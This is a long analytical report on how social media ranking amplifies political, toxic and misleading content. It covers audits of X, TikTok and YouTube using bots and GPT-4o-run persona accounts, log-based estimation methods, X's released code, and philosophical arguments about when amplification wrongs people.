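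The method shows what would happen if someone let YouTube choose every video, but not what would happen if YouTube removed its recommendations. This is because past recommendations may already have influenced the viewing histories, much as they influence follow lists.

Real viewers can also choose selectively. If two of the 15 videos on the homepage are far-right, a bot picking at random will usually play something else, but a committed viewer may pick one of the two every time. The homepage would then be more moderate than the viewer but still help them find far-right videos. The results are strong evidence that YouTube did not pull passive viewers towards extremes in 2023, but weaker evidence that it made committed viewers more moderate.

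They also apply only to YouTube after 2019. That year YouTube changed its recommendations, and it said the change had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Researchers can't recreate the earlier system to check whether its critics were right.

### Accounts run by a language model

Morosini and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to choose each account's actions. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, race, education and political type, based on census data and a Pew Research Center typology of American voters. Eight personas leaned left and six leaned right. The researchers used each persona to run 80 accounts on X, for a total of 1,120.

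From 5 to 28 November 2024, the accounts browsed X eight times a day, using the ranked feed in half of the sessions and the chronological feed in the other half. The model read the text of each post and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts. In this table, the chronological feed is the baseline, and the last two columns give the ratio for each group of accounts.

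| Posts on X | Share of chronological feed | Amplification ratio | Lift | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +1.5 points | +80% | −4% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32% | +4.5 points | +37% | +26% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +5.4 points | +18% | +9% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +3.5 points | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% | −0.4 points | −1% | −17% |

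The overall change in left-leaning posts was not statistically significant. The −1% for left-leaning accounts and the −4% for toxic posts among right-leaning accounts were not significant either. The other figures in the table were significant.

X amplified right-leaning posts by almost the same proportion for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, so Morosini and colleagues think it promoted these posts to everyone instead of matching them to each user's politics. Ranking also showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts, which made their feeds more one-sided. It showed left-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts and sharply increased their exposure to toxic posts. These results point in the same direction as Epstein and colleagues' finding that X's ranking conflicted with Democrats' values more than with Republicans'.

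If 2% of posts in a left-leaning account's chronological feed were toxic, an 80% increase would raise the share to 3.6%. The estimates also rely on only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, regardless of how many accounts each persona had.

Even the chronological feeds contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, although most of the personas leaned left. This may be because the accounts chose whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions. If so, the 23% understates X's influence.

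### The same persona with a different profile

Morosini and colleagues also tested whether X treats people differently because of their age, gender or location. In ordinary data, these traits are hard to separate from behaviour. A 60-year-old and a 25-year-old may see different posts because X uses their ages, or because they like different things.

Of the 80 accounts for each persona, 20 had a profile that matched the persona. For the other 60, the researchers changed only the location, age or gender, with 20 accounts for each change. The language model's instructions stayed the same, so an account with a younger profile still behaved like the older persona. Any systematic difference between the groups should therefore come from X's response to the profile.

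Averaged over all personas, the changes had little effect. The researchers estimated 18 effects, one for each combination of three traits and six kinds of content, and two were significant at the 5% level. An older profile raised the lift of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the lift of polarizing posts by 1.6 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18 tests, and neither effect remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

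The averages could hide effects that differ between personas. For example, X might respond to a female name by adding political posts for one type of user and removing them for another. Among 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the profile changes had no effect on any persona. With only 20 accounts per group, the researchers can't say reliably which personas X treats differently, and they describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

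The mostly null averages are also weaker evidence about gender and location than about age. X requires a date of birth, but it would have had to infer gender from the display name and location from the IP address. If it made no such inference, the experiment couldn't show how X treats users whose gender or location it knows.

### Why the results disagree

These audits seem to show that X leans right and also shows each side its own views, that TikTok favours Republicans, and that YouTube steers users toward the political centre. Much of the disagreement could come from the baselines. For example, the four methods would produce very different results for a platform that ignored its users' politics and gave everyone a feed in which 60% of partisan posts favoured Republicans and 40% favoured Democrats.

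| Comparison | Method used by | Result on the imaginary platform |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning and left-leaning posts shown to a new account | Ye and colleagues | Republican lean of 20 points |
| Partisan account and balanced account | Ye and colleagues | No amplification |
| Republican-seeded and Democratic-seeded account | Ibrahim and colleagues | Republican-seeded account gets 20 points more content from its own side |
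| Recommendations and the choices of a viewer who watches 95% Republican content | Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Moderation, by 35 points |
| Ranked and chronological feed of a left-leaning account that follows 20% Republican content | Morosini and colleagues | Republican posts amplified by 200% |

The two studies of X are also compatible, although Ye and colleagues found that left-leaning accounts saw less from the right and Morosini and colleagues found that they saw more. Suppose right-leaning posts make up 20% of a balanced account's ranked feed, 12% of a left-leaning account's ranked feed and 8% of the left-leaning account's chronological feed. The left-leaning account's ranked feed then has 40% fewer right-leaning posts than the balanced account's, but 50% more than its own chronological feed.

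Some of the differences are probably real. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the TikTok researchers had used a similar method on YouTube and found a left-leaning skew there, so seeding doesn't automatically produce a Republican result. That skew could help explain why far-right viewers on YouTube received more moderate recommendations, but not why far-left viewers did too.

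Platforms also change. Earlier audits found that Twitter's recommendations tended towards the political centre, but Ye and colleagues suggest that X may since have moved towards reinforcing users' views. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that findings from earlier audits were hard to reproduce and remained valid only briefly. All three audits from 2024 took place around a presidential election, so their results may not apply at other times.

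### Whether bots choose as people do

A common objection to all these audits is that an account without tastes can't show what a person would see. Platforms respond to what users choose, and in a simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, clicking at random and choosing by taste led to opposite conclusions about the same recommender.

Ye and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure what X recommends before a user has reacted to anything. If their accounts had liked posts, left- and right-leaning accounts would have liked different ones, and the researchers couldn't have separated X's initial recommendations from its response to those likes. Duskin and colleagues add that passive accounts aren't unusual, since the bottom 75% of Twitter users typically post nothing in a given month. But people who never post still stop at some tweets and scroll past others. X now counts such pauses, so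 the reply is weaker for the current system than for the one in 2022.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that TikTok users have little control over the feed, so differences in what they see are less likely to come from their own choices. But users can swipe a video away after a second, which the researchers' accounts never did. A Democrat who skipped every anti-Democratic video might soon see fewer of them. Researchers could test this by having half of the Democratic-seeded accounts skip those videos.

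Morosini and colleagues argue that their accounts don't have to imitate people perfectly for profiles to be compared. The accounts only need to behave alike within each persona and realistically enough for X to personalize their feeds. If GPT-4o likes too many posts, it does so for both old and young profiles, so much of the error cancels out.

They acknowledge that this defence doesn't cover the amplification figures. The instructions encouraged the model to like a post, follow an account or open replies at least once every five posts, far more often than most people do. Opening the replies to an offensive post counted as an action, so a left-leaning persona that often did this could have led X to show it more toxic posts. Running the same personas with a different language model, or with far fewer actions, would show how much the 80% depends on GPT-4o's behaviour.

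Data from real users give some support to the figures on political leaning. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's ranking also amplified conservative posts by about a fifth for human participants and hardly changed the share of liberal ones. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the studies covered different dates and labelled posts differently, and the share of liberal posts in the humans' chronological feeds was about five times that in the automated accounts' feeds.

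Real viewing histories record what people saw, but they don't show how much of it was due to the algorithm. NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* describes data donated by TikTok users before the 2024 election, in which men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Trump. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project that collected the data, said it was a big question how much of this difference came from the algorithm and how much from what people wanted. An audit that changed only the gender on a TikTok profile could help answer that question, as Morosini and colleagues' design did for X.

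Most automated accounts are also new. The TikTok accounts lasted a week and those run by GPT-4o about three and a half weeks, so the results may not apply to people who have used a platform for years. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used longer histories, but their bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days. Running accounts for a year would be better, but platforms may ban them first. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there. Most of the accounts banned afterwards had shown their interests only indirectly, without actions such as likes. A long audit could therefore lose its most passive accounts and describe only the more active ones.

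## Estimates from platform logs and published code

Data from volunteers and automated accounts include only the posts that a platform showed them. The platform also has data on the posts it passed over, so it can work out what a user would have seen under a different ranking rule without changing anyone's feed.

### Re-sorting the posts a user could have seen

The simplest method is to take every post available to a user at the time of a visit and sort them by the baseline rule. Suppose the accounts a user follows have published 300 posts since the last visit. The ranked feed showed the user 30 of them, 12 of which were political (40%). If the baseline is newest first and 9 of the newest 30 posts were political (30%), ranking produced a lift of 10 percentage points and an amplification ratio of +33% on that visit.

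The log has to include posts that the user never saw. If the platform recorded only the 30 posts a user saw, sorting them by time would give the same 30 posts in a different order, and amplification would appear to be zero. For each visit, researchers need the available posts, their authors and times, the posts that filters removed, and the number of posts the user viewed. They also need a list of the accounts the user followed that day and copies of posts that authors have since deleted.

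A log of the posts that the ranker scored may omit a new post from a friend the user rarely interacts with, because the platform might never have selected it for scoring. To build a chronological baseline, the platform would have to add such posts from the accounts on the user's follow list.

Re-sorting also assumes that people would read equally far down either feed. In Meta's 2020 experiment, people with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation above with the newest 24 posts.

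### Reweighting recorded responses

Re-sorting shows which posts the baseline would have put on the screen, but not how users would have responded to them. Off-policy estimation tries to answer this second question with responses recorded under the existing ranking. A "policy" here is a rule for choosing posts, and the method is "off-policy" because it evaluates a different rule from the one that produced the data. Each recorded response gets a weight:

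Weight = probability that the baseline would show the post ÷ probability that the ranking showed it

Estimated average response under the baseline = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (weight × response)

Here n is the number of recorded displays. The probability that the ranking showed a post is called its propensity, which gives the inverse-propensity formula its name.

Suppose a platform fills one slot with post A 80% of the time and post B 20% of the time, whereas the baseline would show A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. After each of 1,000 displays, the platform asks whether the user wanted to see the post.

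| | Times shown | Answered yes | Weight | Weighted yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 800 | 320 | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 | 80 |
| Post B | 200 | 120 | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 | 480 |

Under the existing ranking, 440 of 1,000 answers (44%) were yes. The estimate for the baseline feed is 560 of 1,000 (56%), although nobody used that feed.

The calculation works because the platform chose between the posts at random and knew the odds. A ranker that always puts the highest-scoring post first shows each post with a probability of 1 or 0. To use the method, a platform has to add randomness to its feed and record the probabilities at the time.

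### Where reweighting fails

If the ranking never shows a post that the baseline would show, the log contains no responses to that post to reweight. Suppose the baseline would give 30% of displays to a third post, C, which the ranking always leaves out. The estimate then covers only 70% of the baseline feed. Researchers can detect the gap because the weights would average 0.7 instead of about 1, but they can't recover the missing responses from the log.

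Posts cause a milder version of the problem when the ranking shows them very rarely. If the ranking shows a post once in 1,000 displays and the baseline would show it half the time, each response to that post gets a weight of 500, so a few users can determine the estimate. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the existing ranking.

Researchers can instead use a model to predict the missing responses, but such predictions are often poor. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a 2016 attempt to predict retweets from a tweet's content and author. The best model explained no more than half of the variation in retweets, and knowing the content hardly improved the predictions.

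Whole feeds are harder to compare than single slots. Ten posts chosen from 100 candidates can form about 63 billion billion different ordered lists, so the log will almost never contain the exact list that the baseline would produce. The weights for the ten positions also multiply, so if the baseline is twice as likely as the ranking to pick the displayed post at every position, the weight for the whole list is 1,024. Researchers can avoid this by weighting each position separately, but they must then assume that a person's response to a post doesn't depend on the posts around it. That assumption is doubtful, because scrolling past five angry posts could change how someone responds to the next one.

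Neither re-sorting nor reweighting can show which other accounts the user would have followed under another system, or what authors would have posted if everyone's feed had changed. A log-based estimate therefore describes a change to one person's feed on one visit, assuming everything before that visit stayed the same.

### What X has published

Anyone with a platform's code, trained models and data could rerun the ranking under different settings. X has released more of its code than other large platforms, but it hasn't released everything needed to do this.

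In March 2023, Twitter published much of its recommendation code, including the scoring formula and its weights, but not the trained models that predict what users will do. Musk promised regular updates. According to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026), none followed, although Narayanan noted on the Knight First Amendment Institute's blog that Twitter changed the weights file once soon after the release.

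X published code for its new recommendation system on 20 January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Musk had said that the release would include all the code for recommending posts and advertisements, and that X would repeat it every four weeks with notes on the changes. In its notes for the ranking model, *Phoenix* (2026), xAI called the published version "example code". X said that an update in May added a pipeline that outsiders could run from start to finish.

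A later release on 13 August added the filters and the weights for different actions, and made the published code 10 to 15 times as large, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said people could run some parts, including the ranker, outside the company.

Running the ranker may not reproduce X's predictions. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the live model's trained weights among the omissions. These are the numbers a neural network learns from data, not the few weights in the scoring formula. The guide also lists the store of who follows whom, the code that assembles each user's history, and several cut-offs that X replaced with a dummy value of 9.99.

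The weights missing from X's published code matter more now than in 2023, because X has moved more of its decisions into the trained model. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that any political bias would now be in the model and could not be found by reading the code. If researchers had the trained model, they could test for bias by giving it pairs of similar posts from the left and the right.

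Researchers would also have to know that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Musk promised to open all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to compare it with the running system. That comparison would be more useful than the release of more code, because a company can change a live setting without changing the public copy.

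### A simulation of misinformation on X

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, studied one part of the 2023 code, the formula that combines predicted actions into a score. Because the formula adds the predictions up, 27 expected likes can make up for the lack of one expected reply. They call this "engagement fungibility". They regard likes and retweets as quick reactions, and replies and quotes (retweets with a comment) as thoughtful ones. They suspected that misinformation benefits because it attracts mostly quick reactions.

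One study used 40.3 million election-related tweets from May to November 2024. It judged credibility by the websites that tweets linked to, and labeled 0.82% of the tweets low-credibility and 1.38% high-credibility. Among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, retweets and quotes that low-credibility tweets received, and 46% for high-credibility tweets.

Li and Gao then trained their own version of Twitter's ranker to predict replies, retweets, likes and quotes, and simulated how 5,000 tweets would spread under different formulas. The alternative with the largest effect multiplies the ordinary score by a "gate":

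Gated score = ordinary score × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(T − θ)/s))

T is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ (theta) is a threshold, and s sets how sharply the gate closes. A tweet at the threshold keeps half its score. With the main settings (θ = 1 and s = 0.5), a tweet with no predicted replies or quotes keeps 12% of its score.

With total exposure held constant, the gate cut the share going to low-credibility tweets by 5% at a threshold of 1 and by 8% at a threshold of 2. Relative to the gated feed, X's formula therefore amplifies these tweets by about 5% or 9%, depending on the threshold. Of 2,083 combinations of weights, 74% shifted exposure towards low-credibility tweets, and none achieved 80% of the gate's effect.

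The weights that X published in August 2026 made no significant difference either. According to Li and Gao, they cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. If a like had the same weight in August as in December, 0.708, this suggests that an ordinary reply still counts for about seven likes, rather than the two that a fifteenfold boost for friends' replies would imply.

The results don't show that X spreads misinformation faster than reliable news, despite the paper's title. In the real data, the average low-credibility tweet got a third as many impressions as the average high-credibility one. Among tweets with equal engagement, the simulated ranker also gave low-credibility tweets lower scores, averaging 3.9 against 4.4 for high-credibility tweets. Li and Gao say the gate "narrows the gap", but they define the gap as low-credibility exposure minus high-credibility exposure. Low-credibility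 tweets already got less exposure, so the gate widens the difference.

The gate also does little about false claims. Among 400 tweets that a language model rated, the gate demoted those with misleading claims slightly less than the others. A check against 851 tweets with Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checks, gave a similar result. Li and Gao accept that the gate isn't a misinformation detector, and they found that adding a separate text classifier with a small weight could demote misleading tweets somewhat more.

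### How far the code supports the result

The released code supports the additive formula and the weights for replies, retweets and likes, but Li and Gao had to supply the rest. Their ranker uses 18 facts about the author, the tweet and the time of day, whereas Twitter's used several thousand, including facts about the person viewing the tweet. They chose the weight for quotes themselves. They also left out negative feedback, such as "not interested", and this omission could affect the result if low-credibility tweets attract more such feedback.

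The simulated ranker also appears to predict something different from Twitter's model. It gives the average tweet a 47% to 49% chance of a like, but tweets in the data received only about two likes per 100 impressions. It probably predicts whether a tweet will get any likes at all, while Twitter's model predicted whether a particular viewer would like it.

The simulation's most questionable assumption is that a tweet with twice the score gets twice the exposure. A real feed sorts the posts for each user and shows only the top of the list. Li and Gao found that the gate left the top 10% of tweets unchanged, so if users saw only those, the gate would have no effect on what they saw. The simulated exposure matched the real distribution of impressions fairly well, and the gate's effect had the same direction in all 46 robustness checks. But those checks used the same link between score and exposure,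 so they can't show whether the effect would persist in a sorted feed.

Treating replies as thoughtful is risky too, because people also reply to argue. A gate that requires predicted replies might therefore favour more ragebait. A trial on live feeds could measure both effects, and Li and Gao also recommend one to measure the size of the gate's benefit.

### What outside researchers can obtain

Morosini and colleagues point out that independent auditors rarely get a platform's internal data or user logs and can't rerun the live algorithm with different inputs. Public data can't replace this access. Li and Gao's election tweet data include the number of impressions for each tweet, but not which users saw it. X's new transparency tool lets some users download a list of labels that may have limited their posts' visibility. If enough people donated these files, researchers could study demotion,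 but they still couldn't determine what any reader would otherwise have seen.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections. They have to specify the data they need and explain why. A platform can ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data, so a company that never recorded which posts its ranking system passed over may be unable to provide that information.

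| Data for a log-based estimate | Purpose | What outsiders can get without the platform's help |
|---|---|---|
| Posts shown, with their positions | Both methods | Yes, from volunteers' browsers |
| Follow list on the day of the visit | Chronological re-sorting | Yes, from volunteers |
| Posts available but not shown | Re-sorting | Only recent posts from followed accounts |
| Users' responses | Reweighting | Partly, since browser extensions miss phone apps |
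| Probability of showing each post | Reweighting | No |

Storing every candidate post would be expensive. At the rate Twitter reported in 2023, five billion runs a day with 1,500 candidates each would produce 7.5 trillion records daily. A random sample of one run in 100,000 would still give researchers 50,000 feeds a day, with 75 million candidate posts.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because such a log reveals what people read and whom they follow. The platform could keep the log on its own servers, run the researchers' baseline rule there and return only the totals. The researchers would then need a way to check that the sample was random and complete, for example by comparing it with feeds that volunteers recorded independently on the same days.

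## When amplification counts as harm

An amplification figure shows how much ranking changed a post's exposure. People who agree on the figure can still disagree about whether the change wronged anyone, which is a moral question.

In a hypothetical example, a ranked feed shows a river authority's flood warning to 40,000 people, when a chronological feed would have shown it to 10,000. That is an amplification ratio of +300%. The ranked feed also shows a post calling one party's voters parasites to 130,000 people instead of 100,000, a ratio of +30%. Ranking brings each post 30,000 extra readers. Most people would welcome the first result and worry about the second, even though the second ratio is a tenth as large.

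Lum and Lazovich trace most worries about amplification to two concerns. One is overtly harmful content, such as extremist material, where any amplification is unwanted. The other is fairness between groups, where the concern is whether one group gains more than another. Some people accept any gap that matches users' interests, while others want ranking to favour traditionally marginalized voices. Critics who share neither concern may still object that ranking overrides an order users can predict, or that it exploits their impulses.

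### Departure from a neutral order

A chronological feed shows users posts from the accounts they chose to follow, without judging the content. On one view, a company that ranks those posts replaces the users' choices with its own judgement, so it owes them a justification whenever its feed differs from the chronological one. The philosopher Seth Lazar accepts part of this argument in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He agrees that newest-first order ignores content and that a company places itself above others when it decides what is good for them to read.

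But no baseline is neutral, and Lazar also thinks the chronological feed's drawbacks are too great. Users have to do all the sorting themselves, and the platform gives up the chance to slow the spread of harmful posts or draw many people's attention to a shared problem. The platform still makes value judgements, for example about who may reply to a post and what to remove. Jason Burton, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, writes in *Algorithmic Amplification for Collective Intelligence* that Telegram and WhatsApp show messages chronologically and have many of the same problems as platforms that rank for engagement.

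Defenders of the chronological feed can make the weaker claim that it is predictable, even if it isn't neutral. Users who know the rule can tell when something is missing, so a company that departs from it should announce the new rule in advance and apply it consistently, as Lazar also demands. By this standard, a secret boost for the owner's posts is wrong even if readers enjoy them, while an announced boost of any size for emergency services is acceptable.

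### What users do and what they endorse

A platform can respond to what its users do and still give them feeds they would not choose. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a user with an impulsive self, who decides what to click, and a reflective self, who may regret it later. Platforms assume that what people do reveals what they want. If impulse drives most clicks, a system that predicts clicks better can leave the user worse off. The researchers think the pursuit of advertising revenue doesn't fully explain this problem, because a company that sincerely wanted happy users could also mistake clicks for preferences.

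This becomes a moral complaint only if we also assume that people's considered preferences should have more authority over their feeds than their impulses do. Khosrowi and Beck go further and question whether recommender systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter for people's welfare.

But considered answers can mislead too. Someone might ask for more foreign news because it sounds respectable, then find it dull. A company that ignored this person's clicks for their own good would be treating them like a child. Lazar also points out that platforms influence their users' preferences, which could affect survey answers as well as clicks.

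A platform can avoid much of this difficulty by letting users decide which of their preferences it should follow. If someone asks for fewer posts about celebrities and the system keeps showing such posts because the person clicks on them, the complaint doesn't depend on anyone else's view of what is good for that person. The platform could also ask users about the same posts again a day later to see which answers stay the same.

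The standard covers fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. The participants in Milli and colleagues' study wanted the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed about as much as those in the chronological one. Ranking by stated preference showed them fewer hostile tweets, but also fewer tweets from their political opponents. Some people may endorse hostility even on reflection. A reader who sincerely wants insults about political opponents has no complaint when a platform supplies them, and any complaint the opponents have must rest on another standard.

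### Unequal treatment of speakers and parties

Suppose Party A would reach 20% of users in chronological feeds and Party B would reach 5%. People who demand equal treatment could mean any of three things:

- **Equal reach.** Ranking would have to amplify Party B by 300% and Party A not at all, even if few people wanted to hear from Party B.
- **Equal ratios.** With +50% for both, Party A would reach 30% and Party B 7.5%. The gap would grow from 15 points to 22.5, and any advantage that Party A owed to past recommendations would grow with it.
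- **Equal opportunity.** Two posts of equal worth to a reader would have an equal chance of appearing in that reader's feed, whoever wrote them. The parties' totals could still differ.

Equal opportunity is the most defensible of these and is close to what Lazar proposes. He adapts a principle that the philosopher John Rawls applied to jobs, under which success may depend on talent and effort but not on morally irrelevant traits. But someone has to define a post's worth, and if the company defines it as predicted engagement, the principle permits almost any gap that the audience produces.

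Companies can defend a gap in amplification between parties by saying that they rank everyone with the same formula and readers respond more to one party. This is only a partial defence, because the company decides which responses count and how much. Suppose ranking amplifies Party A by 60% and Party B by 20%, a gap of 40 percentage points, but the gap is 10 points among posts with the same predicted responses. Predicted responses can't explain those 10 points, so the company has to explain them by some other rule, such as a boost for certain accounts.

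The other 30 points come from differences in how people are expected to respond. If a lower weight on replies would shrink them to 12, then 18 points depend on the weight the company chose, even though readers wrote the replies. The company has a good defence for those 18 points only if it can give a reason for the weight, such as users wanting to see posts with many replies. It is least to blame for the other 12, which would remain under either weight.

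Even those points may be unjust if readers pass over some authors because of their race or sex. An employer who hired only people customers liked to look at would still be to blame, even if the customers shared the blame. Lazar says many platforms show a worrying tendency to give white men a disproportionate share of attention. Platforms can correct for such patterns. Burton cites Spotify, whose researchers added a fairness measure to its algorithm so that it was more likely to recommend new artists and artists from different groups.

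Equal treatment can also conflict with other good rules. If Party A publishes more false claims than Party B, a rule against falsehoods will reduce Party A's exposure more. If the platform applies the rule to both parties alike, that difference is compatible with equal opportunity but not with equal ratios. It also gives Party A a reason to distrust whoever decides what is false.

### Injury to users and to other people

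Anyone who raises the risk of serious harm to others, and could avoid doing so without an unreasonable burden, wrongs them. In ranking, this principle covers people who don't use the platform as well as those who do. The target of a harassment campaign may never have opened an account, so the company can't defend itself by saying that its users accepted the terms of service.

A platform can reply that other people did the harm. One person wrote the threatening post, another acted on it, and a single post usually has a tiny effect on any one reader. Lazar answers with two imaginary cases in which a man is trapped in a tank. In the first, a thousand people each press a button that has a 0.001 chance of flooding the tank. Each button probably does nothing, but the chance that at least one of them floods the tank is 63%. Lazar calls this a stochastic harm. In the second, each button adds one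 litre of water, and the man drowns once there are more than 700 litres. Lazar calls this a collective harm, since no single litre would hurt him.

The platform corresponds to the tank because it combines many small actions into one large injury. Suppose one in every 100,000 readers of a hostile post sends its target a threat. The 30,000 extra readers in the invented case would then send 0.3 extra threats on average, and the extra readers of a thousand such posts would send 300. Lazar thinks the platform should make such posts less visible instead of banning each author, because a ban would be out of proportion to what that author did.

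Speech that deserves protection can also add up to a heavy burden on its target, as when a thousand people complain about a corrupt mayor. Distinguishing this from harmful amplification requires a view of which interests people are entitled to have protected, and avoiding deserved criticism is not one of them. Lazar concedes that judgements about what counts as deceptive or manipulative will remain contentious.

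Some harms come from the mix of posts in a feed rather than from any particular post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments on a simulated platform with 7,295 participants. Ranking by engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts from the participant's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such things, which helped explain their own intentions to post more of them. An algorithm designed to bridge political divides showed fewer of these posts but made participants underestimate how common some of them were.

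In *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust*, Laufer and Nissenbaum argue that algorithms have displaced social processes that people relied on to guide their decisions and keep them informed, which has left society more vulnerable to bad content. If they are right, a company could remove every harmful post without repairing this loss, and no post's amplification ratio would measure it.

### Lazar on the distribution of attention

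Publishing a post takes little effort, but readers have limited time, so attention is scarce. Platforms can't avoid distributing it, because any design brings some posts more readers and others fewer. Lazar argues that distributing a scarce resource among moral equals is a matter of justice. A feed can therefore be unjust even if every post in it is true and every reader is content.

*Amplified Speech*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, describes the history of free speech as largely a struggle for control over the means of amplification, from printing presses to megaphones and now algorithms. Lazar thinks freedom of expression is too narrow a principle for dealing with amplification. Two platforms could leave everyone equally free to speak and still distribute listeners very differently.

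Lazar considers the claims of speakers, audiences and the public as a whole. He thinks speakers should have a fair opportunity to find an audience. Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung, by contrast, defend a fair opportunity to speak but say it "is not a right to have others listen". Lazar thinks people do have some right to a hearing from an appropriate audience, although they can forfeit it by what they say. He also thinks audiences should get what they need to form accurate beliefs, act together, find a community and be entertained. Platforms, in his view, should take particular care not to serve members of oppressed groups worse because of their position in society.

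The public has a claim to what Lazar calls "civic robustness", the capacity of people subject to power to come together and hold the powerful to account. For example, 400 tenants of the same landlord might each post about a broken boiler. If none of them follows another, chronological feeds would not show them one another's posts, but a ranking system could detect the common subject and do so. By Lazar's standard, a platform that could do this but filled their feeds with celebrity gossip instead would be failing the tenants, even though it had not suppressed their posts.

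One objection is that attention belongs to the people who give it. Persuasion's *Attention Is Power* calls for "freedom of attention", under which the systems that compose feeds would work for their users. On this view, Lazar's platform treats readers as a supply of attention to share out among deserving speakers. Lazar replies that platforms can only show people a post, which they remain free to ignore. He also doubts that individual choice can produce collective goods. For example, each tenant might prefer the gossip tonight, even though all of them would be better off if they found one another.

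On that view, it matters who decides what the public needs. Lazar imagines an AI system that distributes attention perfectly by his own standards, and says people could still ask what gave it the right to rule. He prefers that democratic governments give a broad mandate but take no part in daily decisions about content.

Lazar's theory is incomplete even if the right people are in charge. He would trade off speakers' opportunities against audiences' interests, but he doesn't say how much weight to give each. His standard therefore makes it easier to identify clear failures, such as the neglected tenants, than to determine whether a party's amplification of +60% should have been +40%.

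### Users' choices and the YouGov poll

Companies often say that ranking only serves users' choices. People install the app, follow accounts and click on posts, and on X they can switch to a chronological tab. Burton grants that people presumably get some value from what they engage with.

When asked directly, however, more Americans say they prefer chronological feeds (46%) than ranked ones (26%), according to a 2026 survey described in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred ranked ones. According to Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), the preference for chronological order was strongly linked to age, and heavy users may learn to like the algorithm as they adapt to it. It is equally possible that people who like ranked feeds use social media more as a result.

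These preferences are a good reason to offer a chronological feed that is easy to find and stays on once a user selects it. They also weaken the claim that people accept ranked feeds because they want them. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76% of participants had been using X's ranked feed, which was the default. The two samples differ, but the contrast suggests that using a default is poor evidence of preferring it. A company that counts hours of use instead of people also gives the most weight to the heaviest users, who like ranking most.

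The poll does not justify forcing a chronological feed on everyone, because 54% of respondents did not choose it. Respondents also did not compare two real feeds over several weeks, and some may not have pictured the hundreds of posts they would have to scroll past in a chronological feed. People who received chronological feeds in Meta's 2020 experiment used Facebook less, possibly because they were bored or because they found what they wanted sooner.

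Support for a type of feed is also different from support for a law. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* surveyed 1,991 adults in late 2025 and found that 56% opposed a government role in overseeing or regulating major platforms, while 32% supported one. But Reuters (2026) reported in August that a bipartisan majority wanted more government rules for how social media companies do business, including age checks to keep younger children off the platforms. The answers probably depend a great deal on the wording and examples in the questions. Even if every user preferred ranked feeds, someone outside the platform whom an amplified post had put in danger would still have a complaint.

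### Editorial freedom

A newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page, and few people think the editor wrongs anyone by putting a story on page 20. Platforms can claim the same freedom. R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* warns that too much regulation of curation would invite government control over the flow of information. This is a serious concern, because a government that can order a platform to demote "harmful" posts can call its critics' posts harmful.

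Lazar argues that ranking is more than a company's self-expression. A newspaper prints its own selection of articles, but a platform also governs how millions of people communicate with one another. In his view, someone who governs other people's relations can't deny the public a say in the rules by calling them personal expression.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because being free to make a choice doesn't make the choice right. An editor may be free to lead with a cruel and trivial story, and readers may still blame the editor for it. Editorial freedom, which is also a matter of constitutional law in the United States, therefore bears on who may interfere with a ranking, but it is not evidence that the ranking is fair or harmless.

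### Burton on collective judgement

Burton objects to treating amplification as a danger. Nobody can read everything online, so people need algorithms to choose what they see, and those algorithms could aim for something better than engagement. He proposes "intelligence-based ranking", which would show people posts likely to change their beliefs in ways that make the group's overall judgement more accurate.

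The system could work without being given the correct answers. In an earlier experiment by Burton and colleagues, groups of 16 people forecast events such as whether the United States would rejoin the Paris climate agreement by a certain date. They revised their forecasts over four rounds after seeing other members' reasons. In some groups, an algorithm connected people whose forecasts were near the middle with people whose forecasts were far from the rest. On average, these groups became more accurate after discussion, while groups with fixed connections became less accurate.

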